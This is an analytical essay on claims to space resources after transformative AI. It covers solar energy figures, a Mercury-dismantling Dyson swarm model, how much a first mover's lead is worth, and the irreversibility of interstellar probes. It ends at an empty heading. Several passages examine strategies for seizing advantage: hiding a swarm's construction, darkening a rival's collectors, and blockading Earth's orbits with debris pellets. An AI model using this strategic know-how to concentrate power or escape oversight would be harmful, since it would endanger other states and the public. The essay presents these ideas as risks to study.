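# Claims on space resources after transformative AI: first movers, the Outer Space Treaty and proposals to wait

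## What could be claimed in space, and why AI raises the question now

Space resources are the matter, energy, orbits and locations beyond Earth that people or their machines can use. They include sunlight, the metals and water in asteroids, the ice near the Moon's poles, satellite orbits around Earth, and other stars. Apart from orbits near Earth, nobody uses much of this yet, so nobody has had to settle who may take it or who decides. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies, but it leaves open much that would matter if space industry became large.

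Some people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and technology at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They think it could compress decades of space development into a few years. If they are right, a state, a company or an AI system could begin large-scale use of space well before governments had agreed on terms.

### How much there is

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts across all fuels.

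| Flow of energy | Watts | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 8,500 |
| 0.1% of the Sun's output, used at 10% efficiency | 3.8 × 10²² | about 1.9 billion |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 19 trillion |

The third row is the sum behind a figure that turns up often in this debate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, say that solar farms in space could raise energy use more than a billionfold. They assume that collectors catch a thousandth of the Sun's output and turn a tenth of the catch into useful work:

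$$\frac{3.8\times10^{26}\ \text{W}\times 0.001\times 0.1}{2\times10^{13}\ \text{W}}\approx 1.9\times10^{9}$$

A second "billionfold" comes from a different division. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares everything the Sun emits with the sunlight that falls on Earth, which gives about 2.2 billion. The two answers agree by coincidence. One describes a very large but partial industry measured against today's economy, and the other describes taking all of the Sun's light, measured against an Earth that already uses every ray it gets. (MacAskill and Moorhouse also put the Earth's share of sunlight at "around two-billionths", which is about four times too high.)

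Earth could meet a growing economy's energy needs for a while. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would support a hundredfold increase in energy use, though they assume perfect conversion, and real panels would need several times the area. Waste heat sets a harder limit. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 4,000 times present human use, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by around 25°C. Growth on Earth would have to stop well short of that level, and any further growth would have to happen in space.

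Estimates of the resources beyond the solar system mainly show what is at stake and aren't useful for planning. The reachable universe is made up of the galaxies that a craft leaving now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach. Cosmic expansion carries the rest away too fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars in each, for a total of about 10²¹ stars. At 99% of the speed of light, a probe would reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. Nearly all the resources that could shift the balance of power on Earth this century are inside the solar system, even though it contains only a tiny fraction of what anyone could ever claim.

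### Four meanings of "claiming"

Owning, grabbing and controlling an asteroid or a galaxy are different things, though writers on this subject use the words interchangeably. Many of their disagreements depend on the difference. For example, a company that lands machines at an ice deposit near the Moon's south pole might control the deposit without owning it.

A claimant might hold *legal title* to the ground. Courts and other governments would then recognise it as the owner, free to sell or lease the site and to exclude others, even while it had no machines there. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation bears most directly on such claims.

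Or a company might have only a *right to what it extracts*. It would own the water in its tanks but nobody would own the crater, much as a trawler's crew owns its catch without owning the sea. Forethought notes that the United States takes a very permissive view of private extraction. This right is clearly different from title when a mine is small, but the difference shrinks as the mine grows, because a company that may keep whatever it digs up could eventually remove the whole deposit.

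*Exclusive use without title* needs no legal claim. The company's drills, cables and safety distances fill the one good site, and a rival who arrives later has no room to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a first mover, the actor that begins large-scale use before others, could build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space and so establish a presence that others would find hard to challenge, even if its legality were in doubt. Forethought says it is unclear which private uses would breach the treaty. Exclusive use is already a commercial matter in orbit. When SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, Elon Musk announced plans for 100,000 satellites and for data centres in space. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) calls the plans far-fetched and notes that there is no global regime for managing space traffic.

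Finally, *physical control* is the ability to keep others out. A company could have it without legal rights, or have legal rights without it. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever owns a Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun) controls the future, because no economy on Earth could compete with one. The argument depends entirely on ownership in the sense of physical control, which has little to do with legal title.

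Appropriation here means taking something as one's own, either by legal claim or by lasting exclusive use. The definition includes use because someone could take sunlight from others without ever claiming the Sun. A solar collector shades whatever lies behind it, so although one collector would deprive nobody, a swarm that absorbed a sizeable share of the Sun's output would leave less for latecomers.

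*On Owning Galaxies*, an online essay, ridicules the idea that people will soon trade OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. It denies that property rights would survive an AI "singularity", a burst of AI-driven change too fast and deep for present institutions to handle. That may well be right, but the objection applies only to legal title. If deeds become worthless, physical control matters more, and so does who gets there first.

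### Why AI changes the timing

Launch costs were falling before anyone brought AI into the argument. According to *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sending a kilogram to space cost roughly $50,000 on NASA's Space Shuttle and costs less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and SpaceX aims for around $10. But a space industry also needs mines and factories that work in vacuum, which someone has to design, build and run. Using astronauts to build and run them is very expensive. Capable robots would need no air or return journey, and if they could build copies of themselves from local materials, rockets would have to carry up only the first few.

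The case for urgency depends on how fast AI could supply the research and the robots. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. AI adds little to the combined total while its share is small, but once it rivals the human share, the total grows at close to the AI rate. They calculate that achieving a century of technological progress in ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold, roughly doubling every year, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. This far exceeds even the 10,000-fold requirement they set to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.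 They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

The margin depends heavily on the choice of equation. In a footnote, they credit the economist Phil Trammell with a variant in which the work that many researchers can do in parallel runs out first, so progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The same ten-million-fold increase then yields technological growth of about 20% a year, against the 15% that a tenfold speed-up requires. The 20% figure doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once that is included. Nobody has data from a world with ten million times today's research effort to show which equation is right.

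The average rate of progress is also a poor guide to progress in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress where researchers can reason or simulate, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. AI could perhaps design a mining robot in an afternoon and test it in simulation a million times, but a trial on a real asteroid would still take at least as long as the flight there. A "century of progress" mostly in mathematics and software would not include a century of progress in space industry, at least until robots could build and test hardware in large numbers.

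In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which in turn finds better algorithms. They ask when progress would speed up without additional researchers or computing power. This self-sustaining acceleration requires $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$, where $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $\dot A$ is its rate of improvement, $C$ is AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ that follows from a 1% change in $X$. The first term captures whether past progress makes the next step easier or harder, and the second measures the strength of the loop through AI. Fitted to existing data, the condition holds if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI performance, raises the productivity of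 AI research by at least 15%. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate since the arrival of coding agents is about 9%, so the loop is too weak at present. However, they find signs that it is strengthening, stress how uncertain both the data and the model are, and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. The crossing might not be obvious. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold from another model, in which AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration shows, and rapid progress can also happen without self-amplification.

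The shortfall that Cunningham and colleagues find does not refute the century-in-a-decade argument, because the lower end of MacAskill and Moorhouse's projections depends on having enough computers to run AI that can replace human researchers, not on a strong software feedback loop. But Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could improve very quickly at improving AI and still be mediocre at refining metal in orbit, so faster AI research does not by itself imply a race for the asteroids.

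Another reason to raise the question early is that technology might speed up tenfold while treaty conferences probably would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technical change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Negotiators might have a few years, instead of decades, between the first profitable mine and an industry spanning the solar system.

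### From space stations to the allocation of galaxies

The older literature on space settlement was largely about whether people could live in space and what life there would be like. In 1976 *National Geographic* ran an article by Isaac Asimov about a visit to a giant space station in 2026. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that a civilisation able to harness its star could launch probes towards every reachable galaxy using a modest share of its energy. Neither work had to address who would be entitled to the results. 80,000 Hours focused on governance, on the grounds that cheap reusable rockets open space to any country and to private companies.

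MacAskill and Moorhouse list space governance, along with AI takeover, new weapons and the concentration of power, among the "grand challenges" of an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. They define a grand challenge as a development whose handling changes the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate painless extinction and the best outcome a morally motivated, cooperating humanity could produce. They think races for offworld resources qualify because a temporary lead in technology could become a lasting lead in resources, and because the first settlement of other stars might stay fixed indefinitely.

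Forethought says that the parties who would have to negotiate the governance of space expansion do not seriously discuss proposals for it, presumably because they think very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. This disagreement about timing underlies most of the others. A diplomat who expects the first large space industry in 2150 has no reason to use political capital on the issue now.

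*AI 2040*, published by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in July 2026, goes furthest towards treating claims in space as a practical matter. It presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI, delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters also plan for the allocation of space resources, including tradable claims on galaxies, but they kept this out of the main text. They feared that discussing which auction to use for allocating galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor's post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

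The material drew responses even though it had been moved to an epilogue and a supplement. Within the month *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that tradable claims would make today's distribution of wealth permanent in space. In August, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) built on a remark in the supplement about enforcing property rights to propose that every craft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to police any colony the craft founds.

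## How a head start could become control of the solar system

The claim that a small lead in space could grow into control of the solar system draws heavily on a calculation about Mercury. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked how soon a civilisation could collect enough energy to send probes to other galaxies. They chose to power the launches with a Dyson swarm built from material mined on Mercury. In their plan, machines dig up the planet and throw the material into space, factories turn it into solar collectors, and the collectors beam power back to speed up the mining.

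They call this exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows without predicting when anyone will do it. They assume full automation, and they treat AI and self-replicating machines as technologies that humans could plausibly have "over the next few millennia". The Mercury calculation appears in their preprint, but the journal version shortens the whole section containing it to a paragraph.

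### Taking Mercury apart

The model rests on five assumptions:

- One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface supplies the first power.
- The mine receives a third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors as useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest breaks chemical bonds, reprocesses rock or goes to waste.
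- Factories need five years to turn a load of material into collectors and place them in the right orbit.
- Half of the planet is suitable for collectors. Over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, that half comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

On these assumptions Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

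The doubling time is shorter than the five-year build time, though people who discuss the model sometimes treat the two as the same. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts. The mine gets 3,000 of those and uses 300 for lifting, which raises about a tonne of material a year. Half of that is usable, enough for some 130 square metres of new collector. So a collector supplies enough material for another like it in about three days, and almost all the delay comes from the factories. They take five years to process one load, and in that time the same collector supplies material for hundreds more.

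The finished swarm covers 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, about 55 doublings from the first square kilometre. If the last material leaves Mercury in year 31 and becomes collectors in year 36, the swarm's area doubles about every eight months on average. It doubles about six times in four years, so with four years to go the machines have removed only about a sixty-fourth of the planet. On the same assumptions, the swarm does not match humanity's present energy use until about the eleventh year. Before then, anyone who wanted to stop the project would have more energy available than the project did.

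A bigger start and a faster doubling time change the schedule a great deal. In a discussion of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter imagined a colony of 10⁹ kilograms (a million tonnes) growing to roughly the mass of Mercury:

$$\log_2\frac{10^{23}\ \text{kg}}{10^{9}\ \text{kg}}\approx 46.5\ \text{doublings}$$

At one doubling a month, that takes just under four years. The size of the first colony hardly matters, because starting with a thousand tonnes instead of a million adds only ten doublings, or ten months.

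The doubling time matters a great deal, and estimates of it differ widely. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions. It would need 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly, and at that pace 46 doublings would take 23,000 years. Jordan Stone, who has reworked the Mercury model for asteroids, guesses that very capable robots might turn asteroid material into collectors in days or weeks. Nobody has yet built an industry that copies itself from raw rock, so the doubling time can't yet be measured.

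### What a lead is worth

Suppose two actors start with industries of the same size, $K_0$. Both double every $d$ years, but the second starts $L$ years after the first. Once both are running, the ratio between them is

$$r=\frac{K_0\,2^{t/d}}{K_0\,2^{(t-L)/d}}=2^{L/d}$$

Time $t$ cancels, so the ratio stays the same however long they grow. If they keep growing until they have together used up a fixed pool of material or sunlight, the leader ends up with $r/(1+r)$ of it.

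| Doubling time | Share after a one-month lead | Share after a one-year lead | Share after a five-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50.3% | 53% | 67% |
| 1 year | 51% | 67% | 97% |
| 8 months | 52% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 1 month | 67% | 99.98% | nearly 100% |

The value of a year's lead therefore ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on the doubling time, which nobody knows. The model implies a doubling time of eight months, which would give the leader about three-quarters of the resources. Someone who mistook the five-year build time for the doubling time would conclude that a year hardly matters.

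The formula also assumes equal growth rates, no trade, no interference and no redistribution. The gap would shrink if the leader sold machines to the latecomer, if a rival sabotaged the leader's factories, or if a treaty required the leader to hand over part of the proceeds.

Equal growth is the most fragile of these assumptions, because small differences in speed add up over 46 doublings. With yearly doublings, a rival who starts a year late but needs 2% less time for each doubling catches up at about the moment the pool runs out. If the rival's machines double every eleven months, the rival ends up with about seven-eighths of the pool. A latecomer might well have better machines, since the leader has to commit to an early design and AI may keep improving designs after that. A one-year lead protects the leader better when doubling is faster, because at one doubling a month the rival has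 to cut the doubling time by about a quarter just to catch up.

### Three stages of competition

Stone's forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes the race for a swarm as the second of three stages. In the first, one actor might win control of the Earth through the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the solar system, where the prize is a Dyson swarm, and if nobody wins there, to the galaxy. Stone guesses that the Earth stage carries about 70% of the weight in settling the long-term future, the solar system stage about 30%, and the galaxy stage almost none. The galaxy counts for so little because an actor with even a primitive swarm could probably stop others from launching interstellar craft.

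Stone thinks that work on a swarm could start between 2035 and 2060, probably using material from asteroids rather than Mercury, and that a full swarm would then take 20 to 60 years. He calls that range his subjective opinion, and it comes mostly from his own unpublished version of the model.

He calculates that the leader has about 80 times its starting collector area four years after the feedback loop begins, and about 150 times after five years. To draw level at once, a rival would have to invest the same multiple of what the leader originally spent. If the leader spent $500 million, a rival who noticed four years later would need $40 billion. These multipliers imply a doubling time of around eight months, in line with the Mercury model.

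A cost of $40 billion wouldn't stop a large state. *How to Win a Space War* (Keil and Oliver, 2026) puts the cost of a single American satellite system for detecting missile launches at more than $20 billion. Stone argues more convincingly that the leader would keep doubling while the rival manufactured and launched all that equipment.

He underestimates the output of a thousandth of a swarm when he writes that it would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation gives 1.9 billion times present human use even at 10% efficiency, and Armstrong and Sandberg's one-third efficiency would give about 6 billion times. The collectors would have to waste about 96% of the sunlight to produce only 700 million times. The correction strengthens his case, and his remark about timing is still right. A thousandth of a swarm is ten doublings short of a whole one,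 so a builder who has got that far is about 80% of the way through the schedule.

In Stone's scenario, one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them starts making solar panels from what it mines and uses the power to mine more. Its existing equipment and claims give it a lead of about five years. At a doubling time of eight months, that lead is enough for 99.5% of the pool.

A leader could capture a large share of the Sun's energy without controlling everyone else. Stone suggests a leader with five times a rival's energy could destroy the rival's swarm with lasers or missiles, but he concedes it's unclear exactly how. He also says he would be scared if he ran a swarm with human-level AI while someone on Earth had a superintelligence. The leader's swarm would also be weak at first compared with the states it would have to defy. In the Mercury model, it needs about thirteen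 doublings to match present human energy use. Governments would have around a decade to react on that model's schedule, but little more than a year if the industry doubled every month.

### Hiding, shading and shutting the door

A first mover would keep its lead longer if nobody noticed it. Stone suggests it could pass off the early stages of a swarm as ordinary asteroid mining. Collectors only millimetres thick would be almost invisible to telescopes on Earth if they sat edge-on, and the builder could work on asteroids on the far side of the Sun. He is only about 20% sure that anyone could manage this, and even then not for long.

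The rockets would be hard to hide. Keil and Oliver, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, note that launches show up brightly on major powers' infrared missile-warning satellites. But they say that objects become far harder to track the further they are from Earth, and that a satellite that manoeuvres unobserved can take a long time to find again. Rivals might know that a company had sent up mining machines but have little idea what the machines were doing five years later. Exponential growth makes this worse, because a swarm is tiny for most of its history, with about a millionth of its final area twenty doublings before completion.

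Secrecy looks less plausible at the research stage. Someone replied to Stone that the firms and laboratories working on the necessary technology are separate and short of money, and that closing the gap quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme. An effort that large would be difficult to keep secret.

Builders could also hurt a rival by blocking its sunlight. Stone expects them to race into closer and closer orbits around the Sun to get in front of one another, until their collectors can't shed the heat or the material melts. This race may not favour whoever started first. The collector area needed to intercept a given share of sunlight falls with the square of the distance to the Sun, so a swarm at Mercury's distance needs only about a seventh of the area of one at Earth's. A latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could therefore build inside an established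 swarm and darken it. Stone says that the actor with the best design might win.

Or a first mover could try to stop others from leaving Earth at all. Fin Moorhouse examines the idea in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). An actor first plants a self-sufficient industry beyond Earth and then fills low orbits with debris, so that later rockets can't get through. The expected number of fatal collisions per launch is

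$$E[C]=n\sigma vT$$

where $n$ is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, $\sigma$ the area that the rocket presents to them, $v$ their speed relative to it and $T$ the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is $e^{-E[C]}$. Satellites stay in the danger zone for years, but a departing rocket crosses it in about eight minutes, and Moorhouse estimates that today's debris would destroy about one launch in two million.

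Accidental debris probably couldn't close the route to space. In Moorhouse's pessimistic case of Kessler syndrome, a runaway chain in which collisions create debris that causes more collisions, each launch has 0.25 expected collisions, so about 78% of rockets would still get through. But if a deliberate blockade raised that to ten expected collisions per launch, the rest of the world would need around 15,000 launches for an even chance that one succeeded. By Moorhouse's formula, such a blockade would take about 59,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized pellets, roughly thirty times the payload that the whole world put into orbit in 2024. (The tonnages in his article are ten times smaller than his formula implies.) He expects the real requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger still, because the formula assumes ideal fragment sizes and treats every hit as fatal.

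The attempt would meet opposition before it reached physical limits. Other states would see the launches and could attack the launch sites, or hurry their own craft out while the route was still open. Moorhouse also asks why an actor strong enough to hold off everyone else on Earth would bother with debris when it could take over instead. Throwing rock from the Moon would avoid the vulnerable launch sites, but the rock has to slow down to stay in low Earth orbit. Slowing it through repeated passes through the upper atmosphere would take three to six months, and the material would be sand, which can't be steered during those passes.

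Shielding makes the blockade even harder. At these speeds, a thin outer sheet shatters a small fragment into a cloud that a thicker wall behind it can absorb, and the International Space Station already relies on this. Rockets don't carry such shields because collisions are so rare, but Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* describes the extra weight as "big but manageable". In a comment on the article's LessWrong version, Moorhouse says he thinks debris is unlikely to trap civilisation on Earth for any meaningful time, somewhat more likely to make catching up expensive, and more likely still to promote conflict.

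Bombing launch pads would be a more direct method. Keil and Oliver count only about 40 active pads in the world and call denying an enemy access to space the most straightforward way to win a space war. They invest in the industry that would supply such a war, but that doesn't change the number of pads. Bombing a nuclear power's pads would start a war on Earth, though, and a lead in space would help the attacker little if it lost that war.

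### Whether the contest ends on Earth

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others.

Under ordinary exponential growth it couldn't. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grow at the same rate it stays eight times the size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, because a country can then spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. Its growth rate rises with its size:

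$$\frac{dY}{dt}=kY^2,\qquad Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and each one's growth rate is $k$ times its size, with $k=1$. The larger is three times the size of the smaller at $t=0.25$ and eleven times at $t=0.45$. This ratio grows without limit, whereas in the race for a swarm it stays constant if both actors have the same doubling time. A country can therefore pull ahead by starting bigger, even if it doesn't start earlier. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

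Trade weakens the argument. If all other countries trade with each other, the United States, with about 25% of world output, faces a bloc with 75%. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks that is plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The eightfold increase must apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times 25% is more than 100%.) No country makes everything it needs, and semiconductors alone depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson accepts that ending trade would hurt the leader, but a leader whose economy doubled every year or every few weeks might think a temporary loss worth it.

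He also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. He doubts this fear would deter a single country, because its government can stop half its economy from breaking away.

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that latecomers can copy what the leader has already discovered. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and superintelligent systems would soon be telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Much of the new industry would then be outside the United States. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

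A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, thinks it overrates copying. Once AI systems do the research, no human knows the important secrets, so no human can leak them and human spies can't steal them. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone with a head start of years, or maybe months, provided that the others didn't attack it or impose a strict embargo. This argument addresses leaks better than it addresses copying from exported products, because foreign engineers can take a robot apart whoever designed it.

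Davidson is more cautious than Stone about space. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, especially if other countries saw what was at stake, and he leaves open whether the race would be winner-takes-all. But even a proportional grab could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once technology hits its limits and the others catch up, that lead will fade unless the country has already taken 90% of the solar system's resources.

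In a comment under Stone's post, Davidson went further and guessed that the economy on Earth has enough room to grow to give someone a decisive advantage before anyone needed to go to space. Stone replied that he was open to the possibility. If Davidson is right, growth on Earth would mostly decide the outcome before the race for a swarm began.

Another commenter questioned whether anyone would get a long lead. The commenter argued that anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth too, and that every faction with the technology would race to expand rather than wait a year while a rival kept doubling. That's a good reason to expect short leads between actors with the same technology, but even a short lead matters when doubling is fast. With monthly doublings, a one-month lead takes two-thirds of the pool. Stone replies that factions might pursue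 different strategies. A state that is behind on Earth could spend heavily on space while the leader expanded at home.

A single company would find it harder to win on Earth. Davidson imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. The company's capital would have to double nearly nine times to overtake the rest of the world's. He first estimated that such capital would double about once a year soon after human-level AI arrives, which would give rivals almost nine years to break the monopoly. He later decided that AI would by then have improved itself well beyond human level, so faster doubling, and therefore a victory for the company, was more plausible than he had thought.

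### Heat, missing parts and the industry of 2026

Waste heat limits how fast Mercury can be dismantled. Armstrong and Sandberg mention this only in passing, but the blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* examines it. A planet with surface area $A$ and temperature $T$ can radiate $P=\sigma AT^4$ watts, where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. If the swarm sent the Sun's whole output to Mercury and it all became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K. At that temperature Mercury can shed about 10²¹ watts, and even if the machines spent as much energy on lifting material as they lost as heat, removing the planet would take about fifty years. At 2,000 K, where rock is already melting, it would take more than 800 years.

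This heat limit rules out the 31-year schedule for the whole planet, but it weakens the argument about power much less. At 1,000 K, Mercury can still radiate about 200,000 times as much energy as humanity uses, and only energy that reaches the planet counts towards the limit. A first mover could reach that limit and still be far ahead of everyone on Earth.

Asteroids avoid much of the problem because they are small and scattered, so they lose heat easily. But the whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. Half of the belt's material, spread half a millimetre thick, would cover only about 0.7% of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, though even that share of the Sun's output is an enormous amount of energy. Armstrong and Sandberg's most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. At that thickness, the same material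 would cover the sphere more than three times over, before allowing for the struts.

Shortages of materials or parts could slow the growth much earlier. Stone suspects the bottleneck might be some rare material for onboard computers, or argon for thrusters. Machines might also be able to make 99% of their own mass from asteroids but need chips and other parts from Earth for the last 1%.If 2,000 tonnes of parts were launched each year, as much as all the payload put into orbit in 2024, they would support 200,000 tonnes of new machinery a year, however many machines were already at work. The amount of machinery would then grow only as fast as the supply of parts allowed, instead of doubling repeatedly, and whoever made the parts could stop the growth.

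Published estimates of what a Dyson swarm could achieve in a few decades differ enormously. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* describes a swarm around Mars that would supply 18.35 terawatts, the world's power use in 2019, within fifty years. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would supply about seven trillion times as much in 36 years.

Today's space industry is small and concentrated. Keil and Oliver count 14 organisations that successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025: six in China, four in the United States and four elsewhere. The Space Review noted that the leading launch company, SpaceX, is also the leading satellite operator, so other users' access to orbit increasingly depends on its priorities. Even without mining, a company in that position has some of the advantages that Stone gives his asteroid miner.

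By mid-2026 the most ambitious plans were for data centres in orbit. *Orbital data centres can complement terrestrial data centres* (Rousseau and Sherrington, 2026) lists Eric Schmidt's Relativity Space and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin alongside SpaceX, and mentions reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman was talking to the rocket maker Stoke Space. The attraction is steady, intense sunlight. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's prediction that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

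Consultants are less optimistic about orbital data centres. Bain & Company's *Orbital data centers beyond the grid* expects the business to begin scaling only in the early 2030s, although the start-up Starcloud ran computers in orbit in 2025 and SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 to approve an orbital data centre system. BCG's *Space-based data centers cost outlook* puts the current cost of an orbital data centre at 2.5 to 3 times that of one on the ground and doubts that the gap will close.

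Even if Musk is right, an orbital data centre wouldn't start the doubling that the Mercury model describes, because all of its mass would be launched from Earth. Moorhouse puts the growth in launches at very roughly 30% a year. If payload grew at the same rate from 2024, and all of it went towards the million-tonne colony from which the four-year calculation starts, the last of the colony's mass would reach orbit in about 2043. Nobody yet has machines that can make most of their own parts from asteroids or lunar rock, but such machines would bring that date forward.

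## Why claims beyond the solar system would be hard to undo, and what waiting costs

A state or company that took most of the solar system could still give some of it back, and in the early years its rivals might be able to force it to. Probes sent to other stars are different, because once they have left there may be nobody who can stop them. The steps that lead from a mining permit to a settled galaxy differ greatly in how easily someone could reverse them:

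| Step | What undoing it would take | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction licence | Revoking it, perhaps with compensation | The government that issued it |
| Legal precedent | Protests, contrary practice or a new treaty | Many governments acting together |
| Installed industry | Confiscating, sharing or wrecking the machines | The owner's government, or a rival prepared to use force |
| Dyson swarm | The owner's consent, or a war in space | The owner, or a rival with comparable industry |
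| Launched self-replicating probe | Stopping it on the way, or conquering what it builds | Probably nobody |

A licence is easiest to undo because a single government can cancel it. Reversing a precedent doesn't require any physical change, but it takes more than one government. If a dozen governments have let companies sell what they mine and the rest haven't objected, one government can't restore the earlier understanding by changing its mind.

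Haqq-Misra (2023) explains in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that under the Outer Space Treaty, governments must supervise their companies in space and keep jurisdiction over the craft they register. A government could therefore order its own company to hand over a mine, while a foreign government would have to bargain or use force. Haqq-Misra thinks continuous monitoring may be impractical even for a settlement on Mars. Handing over a mine could transfer its machines, but it could not restore ice already burned as rocket fuel.

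A Dyson swarm becomes harder to challenge as it grows. On the Mercury model's schedule, Earth's governments could probably stop it during the first decade, but much later they would need the owner's consent. The owner could still sell collectors or share the power, so a monopoly on sunlight might end peacefully even though nobody could rebuild Mercury.

### Calling back a probe

Suppose a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and its owner changes their mind a year later. A radio message would take 99 years to catch up with it. The nearest stars are about four light-years away, so a probe sent there would have almost a year to start building before the message arrived.

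Longer journeys leave more time to recall or overtake a probe. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and light gets there some 25,000 years ahead of the probe. People could change their minds thousands of years after the launch and still get a message to the probe before it arrives. A craft travelling at 99.9% of light speed could also overtake it, though each kilogram would take about three and a half times as much energy to launch. The common claim that nobody could recall or overtake a probe is therefore true for nearby stars, but it is true for other galaxies only if the first probes already fly about as fast as any craft can. A message would help only if the builders had designed the probe to follow commands sent after launch, and a pursuer would have to find a small, dark object between the galaxies.

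After arrival, one probe builds an industry that can send out more probes. Forethought doubts that anyone could then enforce rules by punishing those who break them. If an aggressor seized an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to hear about it and prepare a response. None of them would have a particular duty to act, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences.

Nobody on Earth could ever find out whether settlers in most of the reachable galaxies had kept their promises. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. He puts their number at about 20 billion, twice MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate. Space expands so fast that a craft that goes more than half of those 16.5 billion light-years can never return, and no signal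 it sends from there will reach Earth. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so about seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies are beyond that halfway distance.

### Attack and defence

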